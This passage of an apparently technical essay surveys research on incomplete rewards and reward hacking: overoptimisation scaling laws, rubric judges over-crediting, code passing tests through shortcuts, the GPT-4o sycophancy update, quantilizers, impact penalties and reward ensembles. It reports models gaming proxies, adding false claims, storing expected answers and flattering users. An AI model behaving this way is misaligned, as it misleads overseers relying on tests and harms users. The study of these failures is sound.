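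As the number of parameters in the proxy grew, β shrank smoothly, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More data helped too, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance at any size. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

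It is unclear whether an omitted feature caused the fall. Both models received the same text, so nothing was missing from the proxy's inputs. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike those in the training data. Their example is a proxy that keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. They compare this with the failure to consider all features in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, but the comparison is loose because the theorem concerns proxies that leave out a feature completely. The shrinking β is also inconclusive, because it would shrink whether larger proxies picked up features that smaller ones missed or measured the same features more accurately.

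The gold model is itself a proxy for what people want, which can bias the results in either direction. If the gold model and the proxy both leave out some harm, the experiment cannot detect it. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, and mention labellers who choose an answer that only appears to match their intent. The gold model may also score unusual replies wrongly, so some of the measured fall could be an error in the gold score rather than a loss of quality.

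A later experiment tested direct alignment algorithms, which train a language model on human comparisons without first fitting a reward model to them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's replies, and found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well. A quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. Correcting for reply length during training did not remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

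### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one and tested it with newer models. In their model, the true rewards of possible replies are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and p is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the expected gain in true reward is at most

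σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The lower of the two limits, one set by K and the other by the amount of data, caps the gain, so raising the higher one doesn't help. The data limit also rises very slowly. If every reply is relevant (p = 1), 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most about 3.8 standard deviations, and 300,000 allow about 5.2.

Their proofs use a proxy that scores each reply at its expected true reward given the comparisons. A reply that no comparison covers gets the overall average. In this model, the selected replies are worth on average exactly what the proxy predicts, so optimising harder never lowers expected true utility. The gain levels off once the information in the comparisons is used up. A proxy can therefore lack most of the relevant information without doing harm, provided that it assigns average scores where it has no evidence. A neural network lacks this safeguard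 because it extrapolates, and may give a very high score to a reply unlike anything in its data.

A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold scores, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The team trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used it to pick the best of up to 8,192 replies to new prompts. The highest gold score that each proxy reached grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation. A formula with log M did practically as well, at 99.0%, but one in which the gain was proportional to M explained only 57.1%. The pattern held when random noise changed a third of the labels.

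Aouad and colleagues approximated reinforcement learning by reweighting replies from an unchanged model, rather than training a language model against the proxies. They did not test human preferences, and the gold model was again the only standard of quality. The experiments show how much an optimiser can gain from a proxy trained on limited data, but they provide little evidence about the effect of leaving out relevant features.

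### Rubrics that leave criteria out

No program can check whether an answer to a medical question is good. Developers therefore write rubrics, lists of weighted criteria for each prompt, and have a language model judge which criteria a reply meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

R = Σ w_k · s_k / Σ w_k

where w_k is the weight of criterion k, and s_k is 1 if the judge considers it met and 0 otherwise. Such a reward can fail because the judge applies a criterion wrongly, or because the rubric lacks a criterion that it needs.

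Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) aimed to separate these two causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on medical and scientific questions. In each field, they used a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, for one run and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, for another. Three frontier models then marked the same replies against the same rubrics, so any difference between their scores and the training judge's came from the judging.

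At regular checkpoints, the team measured the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. Typically, the judge gave credit for a reply that met only part of a criterion, never stated the required point, or only touched on the right topic. This is measurement error rather than omission, because the rubric included the criterion.

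To look for omissions, they had frontier models, some with the rubric and some without, compare the trained model with the original. In the medical run with the strong judge, those with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while those without it preferred the original on 78.4%. The frontier models without the rubric also rated the replies on seven-point scales.

| Quality | Change after training |
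|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

If these judges are right, the training did harm by the starting-state threshold. Training with the weaker judge did more harm, lowering overall quality in medicine by 2.26 points, compared with 0.95 points in the corresponding comparison for the stronger judge. The harm was smallest in the science run with the stronger judge, but overall quality still fell by 0.31 points, and the judges without a rubric preferred the trained model on only 37.6% of prompts.

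The rubric weights may explain this. Criteria that reward a reply for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, made up 90.2% of the total weight, while criteria that require a claim to be true or something undesirable to be absent made up 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria that replies met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% in the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% in the second. At these weights, a rise of about 5 percentage points in the first group would outweigh failing every criterion in the second. The fault is therefore partly omission and partly wrong weighting. The reward covered factual accuracy to some extent, but gave it so little weight that when the model added false claims, this barely lowered its reward.

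Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once and used language models as the standard of quality. They found that longer replies and false claims increased with the rubric score, but did not test the cause. The measures also conflict. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak judge lost a quarter of its gain after its peak but remained better than the original. According to the judges without a rubric, the same training run did the most damage of all. HealthBench also mostly rewards content, with 76.1% of its weight on "contains" criteria, so I would not treat its score as independent evidence of safety.

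Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, saw a similar rise and fall with newer models. They trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, again with GPT-4o mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to questions from other datasets. In medicine, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same answers climbed to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. A constant bias in the stronger judge could not produce this pattern, since it would shift the curve up or down without changing its shape. Yang and colleagues concede that the pattern could still arise if the stronger judge's errors change as the model does.

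The gap between the two judges came from over-crediting, not from a missing criterion, but Yang and colleagues tested a remedy that left criteria out on purpose. At each training step they dropped a random 30% or 50% of each rubric, so no criterion earned a reward every time. For the largest model in science, the stronger judge's average score late in training was 50.4% with the full rubric, 56.8% with the 30% cut and 57.4% with the 50% cut. With the 50% cut, that score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, and the smallest model gained nothing in medicine. A reward that was incomplete at every step did no worse than the full rubric in any of these tests, and usually did better. Because the omissions kept changing, every criterion counted over the whole run, which would not be true of a criterion left out permanently. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a different approach, which repairs a rubric's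 defects before training begins.

### Rewards for passing tests

Developers often train models to write code by rewarding programs that pass a set of tests. Shang and colleagues call such tests inherently incomplete, since they check only some inputs. Rewards for mathematics have a similar gap, because they usually depend on the final answer and not the steps that led to it.

The damage from rewarding any program that passes the tests should depend on how hard the problem is. In an invented example, a model solves an easy problem correctly in 30% of attempts, and in another 2% it writes a program that passes without solving the problem, perhaps by storing the expected answers. If training makes all passing programs more common in the same proportion, about 94% of them will be correct afterwards. On a hard problem, the model might be correct in 0.1% of attempts and still find a shortcut in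 2%. After the same training, about 95% of its passing programs would be shortcuts.

Both cases have the same tests and the same omission. In Shang and colleagues' simplified model of training, the imbalance would grow further, because a common output gains probability faster than a rare one with the same reward. Whether the outcome on the hard problem is harmful depends on how people use the code. Before training, nearly every failure was visible because the program failed its tests. After training, most failures are hidden, which is worse for anyone who relies on the tests to decide which code to use.

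### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a faulty reward in ChatGPT. In late April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

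This can happen without anyone removing a safeguard. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.3 lower than an honest one on the main signal but 0.5 higher on user ratings. If user ratings have a weight of w and the main signal has a weight of 1 − w, the honest reply gets the higher total when w is below 0.375, and the flattering reply does when w is even slightly above it. The combined reward still contains everything it did before, so the fault is a wrong weight. But the user ratings leave out whether the reply was good for the person who liked it, an omission that did little visible damage while a stronger signal outweighed the ratings.

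OpenAI's review before release included no test for sycophancy. The update did well in the standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Such trials measure, among other things, the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the new reward signal used, so they were poorly suited to revealing a fault in that signal. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

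The account is candid but gives no measurements. OpenAI did not publish the weights or the results of retraining the model without the new signal, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. It also says that each change had looked beneficial when tested individually.

### Which failures get into print

Published experiments are a poor guide to how often incomplete rewards fail, because researchers studying these failures choose settings where they expect to find them. Pan and colleagues built all nine of their rewards to be flawed. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, then tested a method for repairing rewards in the same environments because they produce reward hacking. The same few failures can therefore appear in several papers. True reward fell much less often with Karwowski and colleagues' randomly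 generated proxies than with Pan and colleagues' hand-built ones.

The two rubric studies also overlap. Both teams include researchers from the company Scale AI, both trained on rubrics from a collection called RubricHub, and both used GPT-4o mini as the weak judge. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated groups would be.

Successful training runs seldom get their own reports. In the year after GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, and its account describes withdrawing only one. All of OpenAI's updates involve training on imperfect reward signals, yet most of these five apparently did no harm serious enough for the company to withdraw them. But OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy before the withdrawal, so a milder increase in an earlier update could have gone unnoticed.

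## Penalties and filters that do not name the harm

The developers in those experiments trained systems to maximise an incomplete reward. A designer who knows that a reward is incomplete, but not what it lacks, can instead use it only as a filter, keep the system close to familiar behaviour, or penalise large changes to the world. None of these methods measures the harm directly, so they can block it only if it tends to come with something they do measure, such as a low score, an unusual action or disagreement between models.

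### Filtering outputs

Suppose 1% of a system's outputs are harmful, meaning their true utility is below a fixed level, and a filter keeps only outputs with a high proxy score. The proxy has no term for the harm, but harmful outputs may still score higher or lower than the rest, for instance because they tend to be longer. Assume the scores of harmful and harmless outputs are each normally distributed, with the same spread. The table gives the percentage of passing outputs that are harmful.

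| Harmless outputs that pass | Harmful ones score one standard deviation lower | Harmful ones score the same | Harmful ones score one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11% | 1% | 3.8% |
| 1% | 0.04% | 1% | 8.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 25% |

For example, suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are harmful and score one standard deviation higher on average, and the filter passes 1% of harmless outputs. Of the 9,900 harmless outputs, 99 pass. The threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average but only 1.33 above the harmful average, so about 9 of the 100 harmful outputs also pass. Harmful outputs therefore make up about 8.5% of those that pass.

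Whether this filter does harm depends on what happens to the rejected outputs. If nobody replaces them, harmful outputs fall from 100 to 9. If the system keeps generating until 10,000 outputs have passed, about 850 of them are harmful. A chatbot has to answer every prompt, so it usually replaces rejected outputs.

Comparing average scores isn't enough to rule this out. If harmful and harmless outputs have the same average score but the harmful outputs' scores are spread 1.5 times as widely, the 1% filter raises the harmful share from about 1% to about 5.8%. A designer who can recognise the harm could label a sample to find out which column applies, although 1,000 outputs would contain only about ten harmful ones. This check isn't possible for a harm that nobody has noticed.

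### Quantilizers

A filter can select only from outputs that its source already produces, which limits how much harm it can add. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, used this limit to design an alternative to maximisers called a quantilizer. A quantilizer starts from a reference distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by their likelihood. It ranks these actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q. According to *New paper* (2015), MIRI's announcement of the proposal, the expected harm from a quantilizer with q = 0.1 is at most 10 times that of sampling directly from the reference distribution, and with q = 0.01 it is at most 100 times.

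The proof is short. Within the top fraction, a quantilizer keeps the relative probabilities of the actions, so it makes each action at most 1/q times as likely as before. If D(a) is the probability of an action under the reference distribution, Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer and c(a) its cost, which is never negative, then

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a)

A quantilizer doesn't use the cost function to choose an action, so the bound covers harms that nobody has thought of. The bound also applies to each action separately, which makes it stricter than a limit on KL divergence. In the heavy-tailed example, a policy made one-in-a-million errors 2.5% of the time at a KL divergence of only 0.23. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make them at most once in 100,000 actions.

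Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. The selected reply is one of n ordinary replies, so it is harmful at most n times as often as an ordinary reply.

The bound rules out nothing when the reference probability of harm is q or more. If 1% of reference actions are harmful, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 is harmful at most 10% of the time, but with q = 0.01 the limit is 100%. The true figure can be much lower, as the table above shows, but the bound has to cover the worst case because it holds however harm and scores are related.

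Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits true utility into the proxy and an omitted part. If the omitted part is never positive and averages −k under the reference distribution, the quantilizer's expected true utility is at least its expected proxy score minus k/q. Suppose drivers for the courier company deliver 10 parcels an hour on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and their near misses reduce true utility by the equivalent of 1 parcel an hour.

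| q | Average parcels | Highest possible average cost of near misses | Guaranteed true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitating the drivers) | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 12.4 | 2 | 10.4 |
| 0.1 | 15.3 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 0.01 | 18.0 | 100 | −82 |

Mild selection improves the guarantee, and stricter selection soon ruins it. The cost can multiply by 1/q while the number of parcels rises slowly.

The guarantee changes if the omitted part can also be positive. Suppose half of the drivers' shifts include help for customers worth 9, and the other half cause damage worth −11. The average is still −1, as before. But if the damaging shifts are the faster ones, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 selects only those and gets −11, which is worse than the formula's limit of −2. Carey proves a weaker bound for cases where the omitted part has an upper limit. Here that limit is 9, and the bound is −11. If the omitted part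 has no upper limit, quantilizers have no guarantee.

A quantilizer can also fail to limit harm when it makes a series of decisions separately. Suppose a harm occurs only if the system chooses a particular option six days in a row, and the reference distribution includes that option one day in ten. The harm then has a reference probability of one in a million. If the option has the highest proxy score, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 that decides each day separately chooses it every day, and the harm is certain. Choosing whole six-day plans from the top tenth limits the harm's probability to ten times its reference probability, but makes the quantilizer less useful. If daily scores are independent and normal, choosing whole plans raises the expected six-day total by about 4.3 standard deviations of a single day's score, compared with 10.5 for separate choices.

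MIRI lists repeated games among the weaknesses of quantilizers. Quantilizers also do badly if ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad, and they depend strongly on the choice of reference distribution. Designers can use their knowledge of harm in making that choice. For example, a reference distribution that contains only careful people's actions excludes many harmful actions that the reward does not account for.

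Carey tested quantilizers on three games and simulations in which maximising the proxy had bad results. In the first, the true reward depended on how quickly a car reached a finish line, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right, so a maximising agent stayed on the right-hand hill. In the second, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the robot leaned until it fell over. In the third, a pinball game, the agent could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. Carey trained the quantilizers to imitate the demonstrations that scored highest on the proxy.

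In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better on the true reward than agents trained to maximise the proxy. They clearly beat plain imitation of all the demonstrations only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the car and pinball tasks. Pinball was the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. The quantilizers therefore seem to have prevented the harm mainly by staying close to human behaviour, and the proxy added a clear benefit only in the hopping task.

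### Holding the omitted features fixed

Impact penalties limit how much an action changes the world, whether or not a person would have taken that action. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse the ideal version, in which the system can't change any feature the reward omits. From here on, harm again means an outcome worse than the starting state.

Let s_J be the features in the proxy, s_K the omitted features and s_K(0) their starting values. Define the proxy as the true utility of a state whose omitted features have these starting values:

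Ũ(s_J) = U(s_J, s_K(0))

Their Proposition 2 states that the proxy score equals true utility in every state that leaves the omitted features unchanged. The proof only substitutes s_K(0) for s_K. As long as the system stays in such states, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility, so optimisation can continue indefinitely without harm.

In the happiness and beauty example, maximising happiness lowered true utility from 6 to about 4.25 in the world that starts with 3 of each. If beauty has to stay at 3, happiness rises to about 3.58 and true utility to 6.58, close to the maximum of 6.64. In the world that starts with 2 of each, true utility rises from 4 to 6.

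The restriction can also block improvements. The content platform that started with 7 each of diversity and well-being could have raised its true utility from 16 to 20. But keeping those two features at 7 uses 98 of its 100 units of attention, and the other two features already use the remaining 2, so the system can't improve anything. The airline with 1 flight and 2 inspections could have grown to 5 of each, but if it has to keep inspections at 2, it can never schedule more than 2 flights.

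The proposition assumes that the system can leave the omitted features unchanged, whether or not it knows which ones they are. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe these features as a presumably large and unknown set, and expect the idea to remain hard to implement robustly. They also point out that the result doesn't show how much true utility the system will produce. The proxy must also correctly value the features it includes, given the starting values of the others, which is hard for a learned reward to do.

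### Preserving what the agent could achieve

Attainable utility preservation tries to approximate this ideal without a list of features. The designer gives the agent some auxiliary rewards, which need not have anything to do with what people want. The agent then pays a penalty whenever an action changes how well it could pursue them:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) · Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Here R is the proxy, n is the number of auxiliary rewards and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Q_i(s, a) is the highest total of auxiliary reward i that the agent could collect after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing.

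Suppose λ is 0.1 and a warehouse robot can reach its goal by pushing over a stack of crates, which earns 1, or by going around it, which earns 0.9. The single auxiliary reward is for an arbitrary pattern in the robot's camera image. Pushing over the crates changes by 3 the total auxiliary reward the robot could collect, and going around leaves it unchanged. The penalised rewards are then 0.7 and 0.9, so the robot goes around, although no term refers to crates.

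The method assumes that damage makes many different goals harder to achieve. If wrecking a room interferes with most goals, it will probably interfere with an arbitrarily chosen one, so that goal can stand in for the true reward.

The idea first worked in grid worlds with a few dozen states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a larger test environment, concluded that this and similar penalties needed further research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. An agent moves around the grid and earns reward for tasks such as creating grey cells in marked places or removing red ones. The reward ignores green cells, including the harm of destroying them.

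Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried the method in this environment with only one auxiliary reward. To create that reward, they let the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained a small network to compress what it saw into a single number. The agent spent a million steps learning to pursue the auxiliary reward, then trained on the proxy with the penalty. They measured side effects by comparing the final pattern of green cells with the pattern that would have developed without the agent. The table compares this agent with a standard one trained without a penalty.

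| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green cells nearby | Higher | 28% of the standard agent's |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Create grey cells, more green cells nearby | Lower | 63% |
| Create grey cells while other cells appear at random | 111% of the standard agent's | 39% |

The penalty reduced side effects in every task but lowered the agent's reward in only one, although an agent that can destroy less might be expected to get less reward. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty also acted as a useful training signal.

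A simpler penalty, on any difference from the starting grid, did better on side effects than attainable utility preservation in two of the three tasks where nothing changed by itself, but it earned less reward. In the task with randomly appearing cells, the agent with this simpler penalty usually earned no reward. Attainable utility preservation compares each action with doing nothing, so it doesn't penalise the agent for changes that would have happened anyway.

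Other results show how fragile the method was:

- When Turner and colleagues replaced the small network with a random projection of the grid, the penalty helped a lot with the randomly appearing cells but only slightly in the other tasks.
- Side effects tended to increase with the number of different training grids, although they stayed below the standard agent's in every setting.
- More auxiliary rewards, up to eight, did not give the improvement that the small grid worlds had led them to expect.
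- A stronger penalty made the agent more cautious, and beyond a certain strength it stopped moving altogether.

A designer can easily see that an agent has stopped moving, but needs a measure of the harm, such as the green-cell score, to see that the penalty is too weak. The designer of an incomplete reward lacks that measure. Turner and colleagues tuned their settings on one task and then used them on all four, so their results give some evidence that settings carry over between similar tasks. But they evaluated each agent on the grids it had trained on. The penalty also applies only to the learned policy, so the agent can still do serious damage during training.

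The penalty misses any harm that leaves the auxiliary goal as easy to achieve as before. In the epidemic simulation, a long lockdown angered the public, but the agent could set the rules as freely as ever. A chatbot that gives a patient false medical advice does not change what it can do next. The method suits harms that consist of breaking things, and the evidence for it comes from an environment where that was the only harm.

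### Treating the reward as evidence

All these methods use the proxy as written and add a restriction. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, starts from the fact that designers write a reward with particular situations in mind. In its main example, a designer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a pot of gold and to prefer dirt paths. She doesn't expect the robot to meet lava, so she leaves it out of her reward. A robot that maximises her reward drives straight through the lava.

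Inverse reward design treats Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants. It assumes that she is more likely to choose a reward if that reward leads to good behaviour in the environment she designed it for:

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β · true value of the behaviour that the proxy produces there)

In this formula, β describes how reliably Alice chooses good rewards. Combining the formula with a prior over true rewards gives a probability for each true reward she might have. Her environment had no lava, so she was equally likely to choose this reward whether she hates lava, likes it or doesn't care, and the robot remains uncertain which is true.

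Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose that crossing lava is worth −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability, and that going around is worth −2. A robot that maximises expected reward crosses, because crossing is worth 0 on average. A robot that plans for the worst case compares −10 with −2 and goes around. The protection comes from planning for the worst case, and inverse reward design identifies where the robot should do so.

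A cautious robot will also avoid harmless things that Alice didn't think of, such as a new bridge. A more serious problem arises if the original environment already contained the omitted feature. Suppose it had puddles, Alice forgot about them, and the best route under her reward went through several. The method then treats her choice of reward as evidence that she doesn't mind puddles. It therefore protects best against features that are new and that the robot can recognise as new. Carey builds on the same idea, that a system should do well under a class of plausible true rewards.

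### Ensembles and the errors they share

For learned rewards, one can also estimate uncertainty by training several reward models and comparing their scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this on language models for summarising and dialogue. For each of three model sizes, they pretrained five copies from scratch, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy as a reward model five times per task with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

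The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out data from the same source as the training data, but they disagreed on outputs that a language model had selected or learned to produce for a high score. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose a different best reply out of 16 more than half the time, both for summaries and for dialogue. Models with the same pretraining seed disagreed less, and disagreement grew as reinforcement learning moved the language model away from its starting point.

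An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, for example by taking their median or their mean minus their standard deviation. Comparisons determine only the differences between the scores of replies to the same prompt. Each model's scores could therefore be shifted by a different constant for each prompt, which would make their median meaningless. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a training term that pulls the scores towards zero.

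Suppose that one of five models gives an off-topic reply a score of 2 and the others give it −1. The mean is −0.4 and the standard deviation is 1.2, so the ensemble's score, the mean minus the standard deviation, is −1.6. The mistaken model alone would have accepted the reply. If all five models give a long, evasive reply a score of 1, the ensemble's score is also 1. Both situations occurred with real replies in the experiments, though with different numbers.

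Ensembles of reward models did better than single reward models, and ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds did better than those whose members shared one. But some errors remained because all the members made them. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for quality, and the dialogue model overused formulaic answers.

An omitted feature is an extreme case of a shared error. If the courier company fits five reward models to data without near misses, all five make the single model's mistake, even if their random seeds differ. Each adds 20 to the score for a change that lowers true utility by 80, and the standard deviation is 0. If one of the five models has access to near misses and weighs them correctly, it scores the same change −80. The ensemble's mean is then 0 and its standard deviation is 40, so its score, the mean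 minus the standard deviation, is −40, which blocks the change.

The compute required makes this kind of diversity less likely. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several ways to build an ensemble with less compute, such as putting several scoring heads on a shared network, making small trainable additions to one model, or averaging the parameters of models trained under different conditions. Eisenstein and colleagues note that work on the lower-compute methods had covered only members with the same pretraining. These methods save compute by sharing parts of the model, and the shared parts are likely to lead members to make the same errors.

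### Discounting uncertain rewards

A method from April 2026 adds disagreement between annotators. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trains an ensemble of five value estimates and scores each action as

J = μ / (1 + λ · (α·σ_m + β·σ_h))

Here μ is the mean of the estimates, σ_m is their standard deviation, and σ_h is the standard deviation of the rewards that three annotators give. Singha set λ to 2 and both α and β to 0.5. If both standard deviations are 1, an action with a mean estimate of 4 gets a score of 1.33.

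When an action's value is negative, the discount raises its score. An action worth −2 with no uncertainty keeps its score of −2, but one worth −4 with both standard deviations at 1 scores −1.33 and ranks higher. Singha's proof that uncertainty lowers the score covers only positive values. This is a serious gap in a system meant to prevent harm, because the system can rank an uncertain harm above a smaller, certain one.

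Singha's main test is a grid in which an agent should reach a goal worth 10 but can collect 4 each time it enters a trap, a reward that the true objective does not support. In the largest grid, a standard agent entered traps about 4,290 times during the last 100 episodes, while the agent with the discount entered them 274 times, a drop of 93.6%. The agent with the discount probably missed the goal in most episodes, because its average reward was 1.23, and an agent that walked straight to the goal would have received about 8.2 after the small penalty for each step. Singha instead explains the low reward as the intended result of avoiding traps. Singha also reports a gap of 3.2 between the observed and true returns in one comparison, but the returns listed there, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1.

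The three annotators were simulated, with settings given in the appendix. All three report the true reward plus noise. The third annotator's noise has a standard deviation of 1.0 at the traps and 0.2 everywhere else, so the annotators disagree most where the harm is. Singha built this warning into the data. When Singha removed it and kept the disagreement between value estimates, trap visits rose from about 0 to 4, compared with 16 for the standard agent. This result is more informative because a real designer can't make annotators noisier around a harm that nobody has noticed.

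Singha's argument explicitly assumes that the error in the proxy is bounded by a function that increases with the two kinds of uncertainty. This assumption fails in the courier example, where the five reward models agree, and so do annotators who judge shifts only by the number of parcels. The software therefore gets full credit for driving through red lights.

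## Correcting the reward while the system runs

The theorem that optimising an incomplete reward ends in harm, meaning an outcome worse than the starting state, applies to a proxy that never changes. In practice, designers revise rewards after seeing how a system behaves, and a proxy that would eventually cause harm may be harmless if they replace it in time.

### When a changing proxy is safe

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model revision as check-ins at a fixed interval δ. At each check-in, the designer sees how the world has changed and keeps the proxy, replaces it or sends an OFF signal, which stops the system and leaves the world as it is. The proxy can still count only J of the features. The model keeps the compactness assumption and adds that true utility is concave and the cost function convex, so extra units of a feature never become more valuable or require fewer resources as the feature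 grows.

Their content platform illustrates each result. The squares of its four features can sum to at most 100. Suppose again that it starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement quality and 7 each of diversity and well-being. Its true utility is then 16, compared with 20 in the best state, which has 5 of each feature. The proxy can count two features.

Proposition 3 covers the worst case, in which the most the designer can guarantee is a gain of zero, by switching the system off immediately. The proof uses a system that raises a rewarded feature at a tiny rate ε and lowers an omitted one at the rate 1/ε. On the platform, such a system might add 0.01 to revenue while cutting diversity from 7 to 2. The proxy score would rise, which is all the model requires, but true utility would fall from 16 to about 11. The system could do this before the next check-in, however short the interval.

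That system gains nothing by cutting diversity that far. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient system, which never moves the features further from their starting values than its proxy score requires. To add 0.01 to revenue, an efficient system cuts diversity only to about 6.999.

Theorem 3 shows that such a system has a safe region around its present state, where any efficient move that raises the proxy score also raises true utility. The proxy must count the J features with the highest sensitivity (the true utility gained per unit of resources) and value them as true utility does while the omitted features keep their present values. The result holds because moving resources from less sensitive to more sensitive features brings a gain proportional to the distance moved, while the error from treating sensitivities as constant grows with the square of that distance, so the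 gain is larger for small moves.

On the platform, a feature with value s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s), which is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being. A small gain in revenue therefore reduces diversity by only a seventh as much. If the designers had rewarded diversity and well-being instead, each small gain would have reduced revenue or engagement quality by seven times as much, and true utility would have fallen from the first step.

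Proposition 4 covers a series of these safe moves. If the designer picks whichever J features are most sensitive at each check-in, and the system is too slow to leave the safe region between check-ins, true utility keeps rising. Suppose the platform's system moves a distance of 1 a day, raising the two rewarded features equally and cutting the other two equally. True utility reaches 20 after about 6.4 days and is back at its starting value of 16 after about 12.9. Designers who check in every week find it at 19.97 and can stop, while those who check in every two weeks find it at about 14.5 and would have done better without the system. Theorem 3 proves that a safe region exists but does not give its size, so designers can't use it alone to decide whether a week is short enough.

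The guarantee can also stop holding early. An efficient system may reduce only diversity and leave well-being unchanged. Revenue, engagement quality and diversity then reach about 4.1 each, with well-being at 7 and true utility at about 19.4. Three features are now equally sensitive, and a proxy limited to two can't include them all, so Theorem 3 no longer applies.

In Proposition 5, the system reaches the best state through revision combined with the rule that it must leave omitted features unchanged. At each check-in, the proxy counts only the most sensitive feature and the least sensitive one. On the platform, the first proxy can count revenue and diversity. The system moves both to 5, which raises true utility from 16 to 18. The second proxy counts engagement quality and well-being, and moving both to 5 raises true utility to 20. According to the proof, the process stops only when all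 sensitivities are equal and no resources are left over, which is the best state under the concavity and convexity assumptions. The proof doesn't cover the case where the least sensitive feature is already at its lower bound. The system then can't take anything from that feature, and the process may stall below the best state.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that Proposition 5 assumes an efficient system that leaves omitted features alone, and that each of these properties is hard to achieve in practice.

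### The missing measurements

Neth objects that this method needs measurements that designers lacked, which is why they used a proxy. The features the proxy should count change as the world changes, so designers may need to measure any of them at some point. On the platform, these include community well-being, the hardest of the four to measure. Ranking features by sensitivity requires knowing how true utility responds to each, and Proposition 5 requires the system to keep some features constant even though they may be impossible to observe.

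This objection is very strong if designers left features out because they couldn't measure them, and weaker if they had trouble fitting everything into one reward. In the model, the designer sees the whole state at every check-in, and only the number of features in the proxy is limited. The designer needs to know which features are the most sensitive, but not how sensitive each one is. A platform's staff might learn from complaints that users are tired of repetitive posts, but they still couldn't reward diversity until they found a way to score it.

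Neth accepts the broader lesson that changing the proxy can sometimes prevent failure.

### Repairing a reward from comparisons

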